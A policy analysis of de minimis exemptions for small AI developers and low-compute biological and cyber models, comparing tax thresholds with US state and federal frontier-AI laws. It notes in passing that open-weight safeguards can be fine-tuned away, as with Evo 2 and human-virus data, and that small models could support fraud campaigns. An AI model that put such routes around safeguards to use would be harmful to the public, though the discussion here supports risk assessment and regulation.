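# De minimis exemptions and small developers of dangerous AI models

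## What is a de minimis exemption, and why is it hard to apply to AI models?

A de minimis exemption is a rule that frees producers below a stated size or quantity from a tax or a legal duty. The name comes from the Latin legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Such exemptions are common in tax and regulation. US employers with fewer than 15 staff are exempt from the employment rules of the Americans with Disabilities Act, and British firms that make less than a million litres of sugary drinks a year don't pay the country's soft drinks levy. Whether similar exemptions should cover university labs, non-profits and small companies whose AI models could help someone cause serious harm is an open question.

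### Taxing harm and sparing the smallest

Some products harm people who neither make nor buy them. *How Should Governments Use Revenue from Corrective Taxes?* (Marron and Morris, 2016) explains that market prices leave out the cost of this harm, so the products sell too cheaply and people use too much of them. A corrective tax adds the missing cost by making producers pay for the harm they impose on others. Taxes on cigarettes, alcohol and carbon are familiar examples.

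Governments often collect corrective taxes as excise taxes, which *Federal Excise Taxes* (Cilluffo, 2021) defines as selective taxes on specific consumption or behaviour, in contrast to a general sales tax. Some excise taxes have other purposes, such as fuel taxes that pay for roads and the old American taxes on furs and yachts, which aimed to raise money from the rich. Excise taxes can raise large sums. In Britain, taxes on motor fuel, tobacco and alcohol made up around 7% of all tax receipts, according to *How can taxes be designed to discourage socially harmful behaviour* (Stroud, 2020).

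The British soft drinks levy is an everyday example. Since April 2018 producers and importers have paid it on drinks with added sugar, at a lower rate from 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and a higher rate from 8 grams. The levy is meant to reduce childhood obesity, and a producer can lower or avoid the tax by using less sugar. Firms also have compliance costs, meaning whatever they spend to meet a rule or file a tax, apart from the tax itself. *Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2016), the policy paper that set out the measure, lists these as learning the rules, training staff, registering with the tax authority, building a reporting system, filing quarterly returns and keeping records. The government expected the impact on the roughly 300 British producers to be negligible, but it still chose to exempt the smallest. The *Finance Act 2017* sets the threshold at 1 million litres.

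*Does Size Matter?*, Bradford's economic analysis of small business exemptions, gives the standard argument for exempting small firms. Much of the cost of complying with a regulation is fixed. Reading the regulation and designing a form for it takes about as long in a firm that hires five people as in one that hires five hundred. But the benefit of applying the regulation grows with the amount of conduct it covers, so below some size, covering a firm costs more than the harm it prevents.

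Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that compliance costs every drinks maker £10,000 a year plus 1p per litre, and averts 5p of harm per litre. A firm that makes 100,000 litres a year then spends £11,000 to avert £5,000 of harm, which leaves society as well as the firm worse off. A firm that makes 10 million litres spends £110,000 to avert £500,000 of harm. The break-even point is 250,000 litres, so society is better off if the government exempts every firm that makes less than that.

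Studies mostly support the claim about costs. Bradford cites an estimate that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, about 60% more than larger firms did. He is wary of this literature because firms have a political motive to overstate their costs and agencies have one to understate them, but the studies use different methods and most reach similar conclusions. He treats the claim about benefits as nearly self-evident, and for most regulation it is; a closed factory, for example, emits nothing. The difficulty with AI models begins with this claim about benefits.

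### The models in question

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from data instead of hand-written instructions. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, and is a rough measure of the project's size. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The most expensive stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

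A developer can avoid most of that cost by starting from a model that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

Biological design tools and narrow cyber models are the main worry among cheaper models. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, gives Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 as one example, which predicts the structure of biological molecules and how they interact. Halstead notes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools already contribute to vaccine development and cancer therapy, but he worries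 that certain kinds could help a malicious actor develop a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible than any known one.

Experts disagree on whether these tools count as specialised. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of its type to many tasks. Halstead finds it unclear whether the European Union's legal definition of a general-purpose model could cover biological tools.

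A narrow cyber model is a model built or fine-tuned mainly to find or exploit software weaknesses. A company can use one to find and repair flaws before they are exploited, but an attacker can use the same findings to break in. Underground marketplaces now offer ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Criminals who sell such tools will not file reports whatever the threshold, so the argument about exemptions concerns lawful developers.

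How a developer releases a model matters as much as what the model does. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and answer users' requests from there, or it can release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe open release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but nobody can recall an open one. After an open release, the developer cannot see who uses the weights or fix copies that have already been downloaded. A user can fine-tune the safeguards away and pass the altered version on. Tse and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, give equal space to the benefits of open release, which lets outsiders check a developer's claims and lets poorly funded researchers build on models they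 could not have trained.

Halstead reports that users can download, modify and run the vast majority of cutting-edge biological tools, which he attributes partly to biomedical research's strong open science customs.

### A small developer or a small model?

"Small" can describe a model's developer or the amount of computation used to train the model. A small developer is a university lab, non-profit or company with little revenue, staff or spending, whatever the size of its models. A low-compute model is trained with far less computation than the largest general-purpose models, whoever trained it. Legislators can base an exemption on either measure, and the choice affects which models are exempt. The table compares a hypothetical law that exempts developers with little revenue and another that exempts models trained with little computation.

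| | Low-compute model | High-compute model |
|---|---|---|
| Small developer | A university lab's protein-design model: exempt under both laws | A start-up with investors' money and no sales yet, training a large general-purpose model: exempt under the revenue law only |
| Large developer | AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind: exempt under the compute law only | GPT-5, from OpenAI: exempt under neither |

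AlphaFold 2 comes from one of the richest companies in the world, but it took little computation compared with large chatbots. In 2024, Halstead found only three publicly known biological models that appeared to exceed 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the threshold above which a US executive order then required developers to report such models. AlphaFold 2 was not one of the three. Developers can also move between cells of the table. Z.AI grew out of technology transfer from Tsinghua University and has since released an open model with a trillion parameters.

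The start-up in the table would lose its exemption if the law were based on spending instead of revenue, because the chips still have to be paid for. So the choice of measure matters even after a legislator has decided to base the exemption on the developer's size. Bradford cites a 1981 survey of US regulation in which the most common measures were number of employees, operating revenue, assets and market share, none of which shows what a model can do.

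Compute is a closer proxy, at least for chatbots, because it predicts their capabilities well. Halstead says it is an open question how good a proxy compute is for biological tools, because the tools differ so much from one another.

### Why the usual argument fails

With soft drinks, litres measure the size of the producer and also, roughly, the harm. A firm that makes less than a million litres cannot sell more than a million litres' worth of sugar, so the government knows the most harm that exempting the firm could allow. Bradford's case for exemptions depends on this kind of link. It holds even if the legal scholar Richard Pierce is right that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation exists to prevent. A firm with almost no output does almost no harm, even if its harm per unit is high, and the fixed cost of regulating it does not shrink with its output.

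"Size" in that argument means the amount of harmful conduct. Once a developer has published a model, its revenue, staff and training compute don't measure this. A lab with no sales can post a model's weights online, and its costs will be almost the same whether ten people download them or a million. The effects of those copies depend on the model's abilities and on who obtains it. The problem is milder when a developer hosts its model, because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off abusers.

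Low training compute may even increase the risk in one respect. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial hardware and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. A model that was cheap to train will usually be cheap to run, so that barrier offers less protection. Even so, Halstead judged in 2024 that novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully because they lacked scientific knowledge and programming skill, though he expected general-purpose AI systems to make up for some of that in time.

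There is still a case for an exemption. Most small developers make nothing dangerous, and there are a great many of them, so a duty on every developer would fall mainly on harmless work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. In an earlier assessment of 57 state-of-the-art tools, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on, 13 received a "Red" rating for high concern and 15 an "Amber" one, leaving just over half with neither. Those 57 were advanced tools, so the worrying share of the whole field is probably much lower. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also sets aside many defensive and analytic tools in its brief on the subject, including tools for benign classification and quality control.

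Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 small developers would each spend $20,000 a year on compliance, and that 20 of them make something dangerous. Covering everyone would cost $20 million a year, of which $19.6 million would fall on harmless work. The total comes to $1 million per dangerous model, so the rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in ten thousand for each of those models. Someone who thinks the true reduction is one in a million should favour the exemption, while someone who thinks it is one in a thousand should oppose it. Nobody has measured this probability, and it can't be estimated from the developers' accounts. The calculation would also change completely if a regulator could identify the 20 at little cost.

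So the case for or against an exemption has to draw on indirect evidence. Existing AI laws and bills show which thresholds legislators have picked and whom those thresholds miss, but most are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects. Economists have worked out conditions under which exempting small producers of harm is efficient, but those results depend on assumptions about how harm varies with size. The longest record comes from other taxes. The US Congress, for example, cut alcohol taxes in 2017, primarily for small producers, and made the cuts permanent in 2020. But beer can't be copied as an AI model can, so experience with such taxes is a better guide to how firms behave near a threshold than to how much harm an exempt AI developer could enable. Rules on hazardous materials may be a closer comparison, since some use a hazard-based threshold, which depends on how dangerous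 the product is rather than how large its producer is.

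## Who builds small AI models with dangerous capabilities, and how strong is the evidence of danger?

The 13 Red and 15 Amber ratings come from the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. The index is meant to separate worrying biological tools from harmless ones.

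### How the Global Risk Index rates tools

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) defines eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and predicting pathogens' properties. It searched for tools in every category, found 1,131 and picked 57 that it judged to be at the frontier. Assessors then scored each of the 57 on the capabilities that would help someone misuse it, and on how mature and available it was.

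The index combines these scores into one rating. It recommends action on Red tools, review and possible action on Amber tools, and no immediate action on the other 29. According to RAND, several Red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 61.5% of the Red tools, or 8 of 13, are fully open source. The rating depends partly on availability, so if two tools have the same abilities and only one is open, the open one should score higher. Some of the openness among Red tools therefore comes from the scoring, and the figure alone doesn't show that the makers of dangerous tools are especially careless.

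Comparing openness with capability alone is more informative, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the index found no correlation between them. A weak correlation could go undetected in such a small sample, but there is no sign that developers generally withhold the tools that would be most useful to an attacker.

The index also describes a growing field at a single point in time. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND is developing its Risk Index Observatory to keep the assessments current. Software would search the web for new tools, a language model would screen their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones that look most concerning. RAND will publish summaries on a public website and give the detailed assessments to trusted government users. It also plans a calculator that estimates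 a model's risk from details its developer enters, though the result won't certify that the model is safe.

If the observatory works, regulators could identify dangerous models more cheaply, which would weaken the case for exempting every small developer. The observatory would still depend on expert judgement, and the calculator's reliability would depend on the accuracy of developers' answers.

### Mostly universities, with more companies at the top

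The public can't tell who built the Red tools, because the index doesn't name any of its 57 finalists. In a short hackathon paper, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid giving attackers a list. Zakaria says only that the 57 came from 24 countries.

A larger survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, used language models to sift about 34,000 papers and compiled a database of 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024. Universities built the vast majority of them, followed by research institutes and then companies.

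Companies are far more common among the 72 models that Epoch AI calls notable, for example because other researchers cite them often or a prominent group built them. But these 72 include the leading chatbots, so the group overstates the role of companies in specialised tools. The survey is also incomplete, because it has developer information for only about 72% of its models and misses much of what drug companies build for their own use.

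The typical developer of specialised models is a university group, but the best-known models come from several kinds of developer. The Arc Institute, a non-profit, made Evo 2, which analyses and generates DNA sequences. The company EvolutionaryScale made the protein model ESM3, and Google DeepMind made AlphaProteo, which only selected researchers can use. A law that covered only university groups or only companies would therefore miss some of the most capable tools.

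Many of the smaller developers also start from someone else's work. About one in five models in the database is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and 58 of them build on ESM-2, a family of protein models originally from Meta. When a lab fine-tunes ESM-2, its own spending and computation understate what went into the finished model, which is a problem for any exemption based on either measure.

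### Few developers report safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any form of safeguard. Its source, Villalobos and Atanasov's 2025 post *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, gives slightly different numbers, with safeguards on fewer than 3% of over 360 models. The discrepancy hardly matters, because Epoch AI found nearly the same share, 3.2%, in its later database of 1,196 models.

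The 3.2% figure overstates how well specialised tools are protected because it includes the leading chatbots. In that database, 95% of the leading chatbots have safeguards, but only 1.4% of the other models (about 17) do. Chatbot developers usually filter requests and answers while people use the model, and many restrict access. Developers of biological models more often adjust the model after training or leave dangerous sequences out of the training data.

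Someone who has the weights may be able to undo such measures. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a later study in which researchers fine-tuned the model on data from 110 such viruses. This gave it a modest ability of the kind the filtering was meant to prevent.

Many of the 97% of biological tools that the survey recorded as having no safeguards may not need any. The share of dangerous tools with safeguards would be a more useful figure, but Epoch AI doesn't rate how dangerous the models are. Its researchers also relied on what developers wrote in their papers. They checked by hand every model recorded as having safeguards, so they should have caught most false claims of protection, but they may have missed some real safeguards.

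Perhaps more troubling, only 2.5% of the models have a documented risk assessment. For most of the others, the developer hasn't published a judgement on whether the model is dangerous. A short compulsory assessment would fill that gap and cost far less than a full set of safeguards, but the people best placed to write it would also have an interest in finding little risk.

### How much computation the tools take

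Epoch AI has estimates of training compute for only a small subset of the biological models in its database. These estimates range from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a ten-million-fold difference. The largest biology training runs use about a hundredth of the computation used to train the most advanced general-purpose models. Most of the models in the database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters (weights).

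A rough calculation places Evo 2 at the top of the range. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of items in the training data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and about 9 trillion DNA base pairs of training data, which gives about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, though the rule is only approximate for a model with a different design. Halstead counted fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations for AlphaFold 2.

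The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Evo 2 used about a fifth of that. Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would cost in the high millions of dollars, which is more than most university labs can afford, but most of the models in its database would cost far less.

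Lowering the compute threshold would catch more of these models, but not necessarily the most dangerous ones. Epoch AI argues that the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does, and suspects that compute matters even less for the abilities relevant to misuse. If so, a small model trained on unusual data could be more worrying than a large one trained without it. A threshold based on compute alone would have to be so low to catch that small model that it would cover nearly the whole field.

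### Small language models, fraud and hacking

Language models are also becoming cheaper to run. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a preprint by a RAND researcher, looks at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which Puri calls "low-compute". But parameter count mainly determines what hardware a user needs to run a model, and a company can spend a great deal training a model that runs on a laptop. Meta, a large developer, makes the Llama models that feature prominently in Puri's data.

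Puri downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests, including ones for mathematics and reasoning. He then looked at how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. He admits that developers may tune their models to do well on such tests, so the true improvement could be smaller.

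He then estimated what hardware an attacker would need for four kinds of campaign: disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. To keep the scale realistic, he started from historical cases, such as a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit. He broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computation each piece took on a single Nvidia V100 chip, and varied uncertain quantities such as the length of a voicemail. That chip or a high-end Apple computer could have handled most of the campaigns. Ten of the Nvidia chips, which he says would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would have covered even his highest estimates.

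This shows that a shortage of computing power wouldn't stop such a campaign, but not that the campaign would succeed. Puri assumes that small models can produce convincing enough material, which he concedes nobody has fully proven. Some of the studies he cites support this assumption, including one in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and another in which people identified deepfake faces only about 60% of the time. His evidence on phishing is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model from a large company. He infers that small models could do as well because several have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking.

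Puri also measured some ordinary uses of AI, including protein research and call-centre transcription, and found that each took more computation than any of the attacks. Regulators who lowered a limit on computing power far enough to stop the attacks would therefore stop these legitimate uses first. This finding is more convincing than the part of the paper about harm, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone would fall for the deepfakes.

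None of his tests involved breaking into a computer, so they provide little evidence about narrow cyber models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI systems have become better at finding software weaknesses. It adds that AI companies increasingly report attackers using their models, but these are companies' accounts of their own products, and incident reports rarely show how much difference the AI made. Laboratory tests can overstate a model's abilities if it saw the answers in training, or understate them if the testers miss abilities that someone with better supporting software would find.

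That evidence mainly concerns general-purpose systems, and a good result for a leading chatbot doesn't show whether a small specialised model could do the same. Specialised training might make up for a lack of size, but researchers would have to test the small models on realistic targets to find out.

### How much danger do biological tools add?

To hurt people with a biological agent designed on a computer, someone would need materials, equipment and enough laboratory skill to produce a working version. Sceptics think these obstacles matter much more than access to software, and some experimental evidence supports their view.

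*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a randomised study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that modelled parts of a virology procedure. Access to language models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, although novices with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. Two earlier studies, by OpenAI and RAND, also found no statistically significant benefit from language models over the internet alone when participants answered questions or planned an attack.

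Newer results suggest that language models do help novices with work on a computer. In a 2026 study that the same review cites, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a range of digital tasks relevant to biosecurity. According to another analysis, experts overstate the importance of hands-on skill, because current models can give accurate guidance through a demanding laboratory procedure. But the 153-person study suggests that there can be a large gap between a model giving accurate guidance and a novice succeeding with it. Participants in that study used models that are now more than a year old, so it would be worth repeating with current ones.

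All these studies tested chatbots, which come mostly from large companies. There is less evidence about specialised biological tools. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. But the review also cites work suggesting that Evo 2's viable designs stay close to known sequences, and it found no published study with experimental confirmation of a new human pathogen designed by AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-generated biological designs often don't work as intended, so somebody still has to make and test them.

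A Red rating records what experts think someone could do with a tool. It does not mean that the tool has hurt anyone. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the research on chatbots and biological tools and found it immature and often speculative. Chatbots have since had more testing, but *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a LessWrong post, argues that there is still little published work that directly measures the dangerous capabilities of biological models. Cataloguing a model's size and whether its weights are open does not necessarily show what anyone could do with it.

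Sceptics can fairly ask for such measurements before a university lab has to pay for compliance. But the absence of a disaster so far is only weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of one is very low, a few years without one are likely even if the tools have doubled that chance. Other researchers would rather act sooner. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August that recommends protecting biological tools and datasets as one of nine measures, even though the same tools and datasets contribute to medical advances.

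Much of the disagreement arises because the danger depends on who uses the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that lone actors would gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and would still struggle with the physical work. An organised group could pool its members' skills and equipment. States already have most of what they need, but even a small improvement could matter when used by specialists with good laboratories. Studies of novices therefore leave out the people who could do most with a specialised design tool. Such people are far rarer than novices, and fewer still would want to cause a pandemic.

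Another reply to the sceptics is that novices may no longer have to operate the tools themselves. Biological tools often require a user to prepare data in a particular format, write scripts and interpret technical results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, argues that AI agents could take over much of this work. An agent can plan a task and carry it out with other software, so it could choose a suitable tool, run it and explain the output to someone who has never used a command line. It could be dangerous without discovering any new biology, by making existing capabilities easier to use.

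There is some evidence that AI systems can do or assist with technical work in biology. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND evaluation from June 2026 in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes ABC-Bench, a test in which every agent beat the median human expert on tasks that included DNA design and laboratory automation. In three follow-up experiments, scripts written by one of OpenAI's models successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Another system, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers carry out gene-editing experiments.

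These results weaken the argument that the tools are too hard to use. They weaken the argument about laboratory skill less, because junior researchers already have laboratory experience and few novices own a robot. The Frontier Model Forum calls its findings preliminary and accepts that agents might reduce the practical burden of an attack without changing the underlying scientific challenge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little research on how much easier chat interfaces make these tools to use, and that the effect on overall risk is unclear. Automated laboratories that take orders over the internet could eventually let novices avoid some of the physical work, but the laboratories' owners would also have a chance to check what they are asked to make.

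If the danger comes from agents and tools together, a government could regulate the agents' developers and exempt the small toolmakers. The most capable agents come from large companies, which can monitor how customers use them and block suspicious requests. This would be cheaper than regulating hundreds of university groups, and it would protect against some misuse of tools that are already public. It would protect much less against misuse of agents with open weights, and not at all against experts who can use the tools without an agent.

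## Which developers do current AI laws and bills leave out?

American lawmakers have mostly chosen to regulate the developers of the largest general-purpose models, not the makers of specialised tools. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI, and all three apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, was trained with about a fiftieth of that. A bill before Congress has the same threshold. The European Union's threshold is much lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, but under the European Commission's guidelines a general-purpose model should also generate language, images or video, and it is unclear whether a protein counts as language.

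### The three state laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

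A company that trained a protein model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations could argue that it falls outside the definition of a foundation model because it produces only proteins, so its output isn't general. Legislators who wanted to cover biological tools would probably have to change this definition as well as lower the compute threshold.

Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer and has fairly light duties. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year are large frontier developers and have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise their risk assessments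 when they release a model. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million. This aggregation rule, which treats affiliated firms as one, stops a rich company from escaping the heavier duties by moving its models into a subsidiary.

New York now has the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which takes effect the same day, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The bill's engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on making frontier developers publish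 safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

The three laws differ more in what they require than in whom they cover. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

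In New York and Illinois, the clauses that set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation cover only large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a huge model before it had much revenue would still have to report a serious incident, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, the main worry about biological design tools, but only if a frontier model provides the help. If an attacker used a large company's AI agent to operate a university's protein-design tool, the company could have duties under these laws, but the university would have none.

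New York and Illinois also make large frontier developers pay for administering the law. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides the regulator's expenses among these developers in "pro rata shares", and Illinois has a similar fee. Neither text specifies what the shares are proportional to.

These charges exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less, much as a tax might exempt small producers. They are not corrective taxes, however, because they fund supervision without rewarding developers for reducing the danger. Suppose the regulator spends $6 million a year and splits the bill equally among six developers. Each would pay $1 million, even if it made its models much safer.

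### What New York changed before the law took effect

New York's legislature first passed a rather different bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. It defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

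The amended law measures revenue instead. A start-up with no sales that spent $300 million training a frontier model would have had all the duties in the original bill, but would have only the light ones under the amended law.

The original bill also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The final version leaves distilled models out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

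This change gave small developers very little, because the original bill placed its duties only on large developers. A company that had spent $6 million distilling someone else's model would have owned a frontier model, but it would have had no duties because it wasn't a large developer. The clause would mainly have affected big companies, which would have needed a safety protocol for the cheaper versions of their own best models.

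New York's RAISE Act originally did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. The amended law limits this exemption to accredited institutions in New York State, but it exempts their academic research on AI models from every part of the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amended law also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California's definitions contain no such exemption, and neither does the main part of the Illinois text.

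The university exemption currently makes almost no difference. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply that a training run above the threshold would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a university lab could afford. The exemption would become important if New York lowered its compute threshold to cover biological tools, because it would then exempt the universities that build most of them, at least within the state.

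### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an earlier draft of that framework with the state laws. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action.

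The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Trahan's office confirms in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Act sorts developers of these models by both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, and again counts affiliates.

| | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
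|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A large frontier developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A very large developer would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether it was keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

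A developer has to meet both conditions to move up a tier. A company that spent $3 billion on AI in three years and sold nothing would therefore avoid the heavier duties, as it would under the state laws. It would become large under the federal bill once its sales over three years passed $50 million, whereas in California it could earn $500 million in a single year before becoming large. But a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent only $800 million on AI over three years would not be large under the federal bill, though it would be in all three states if it trained a frontier model.

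The bill would also let a federal official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to choose levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. These instructions would be hard to follow without the power to lower the thresholds. If better algorithms allowed a developer to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, it would be sensible to lower the compute threshold, but that would take a new act of Congress.

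### An earlier threshold for biology

The United States briefly had a much lower threshold for biological models. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to give the government information about certain powerful models, including the results of safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models but 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The order had no revenue condition.

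President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither the three state laws nor the FRONTIER Act has a separate threshold for biology. Few biological models lost coverage, since Halstead had counted only three above the order's threshold. For the same reason, the order cannot have imposed much of a burden on biology as a whole. The order shows that a government can cover some biological tools without covering every chatbot of the same size, by setting different thresholds for different kinds of model.

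### Why legislators set the thresholds so high

The California legislature explains in SB 53's findings that it is concerned about serious risks from the most advanced systems and wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also concedes that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

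The exemption is based on the judgement that the danger is currently concentrated at the frontier. That is reasonable for chatbots, whose abilities depend heavily on compute, but much less certain for biological tools. The legislature also gave itself no good way to notice if it was wrong. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the law directs it to keep them focused on frontier models and "well-resourced" developers. If the department followed those instructions closely, it would have little reason to propose covering a dangerous protein model from a university.

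Political bargaining also pushed the thresholds up. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that the bill's supporters accepted to address opposition. The changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, still opposed the bill. Because the changes were made to address opposition, they don't show whether the models left out are safe.

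In Congress, Obernolte has justified the FRONTIER Act in similar terms. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes him as wanting rules that keep pace with AI without harming American innovation and that focus oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models.

Laws also use revenue and compute for practical reasons. When the California department reviews the definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue and compute meet the first two criteria fairly well, because a company knows its past revenue and plans its training runs in advance. Compute is harder for outsiders to check, as the gaps in Epoch AI's estimates suggest. A test of how dangerous the model is would do worse, since the developer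 usually has to build the model before anyone can test it.

Governor Gavin Newsom had himself criticised the focus on size. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill aimed at the largest models, and his veto message warned that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold:

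- **Developer-level thresholds** measure the organisation, for example its number of employees.
- **Cost-level thresholds** measure what went into the model, such as training compute or money.
- **Model-level thresholds** measure what the model can do, for example its results on tests of dangerous capabilities.
- **Impact-level thresholds** measure how widely people use the model, for example its number of commercial users.

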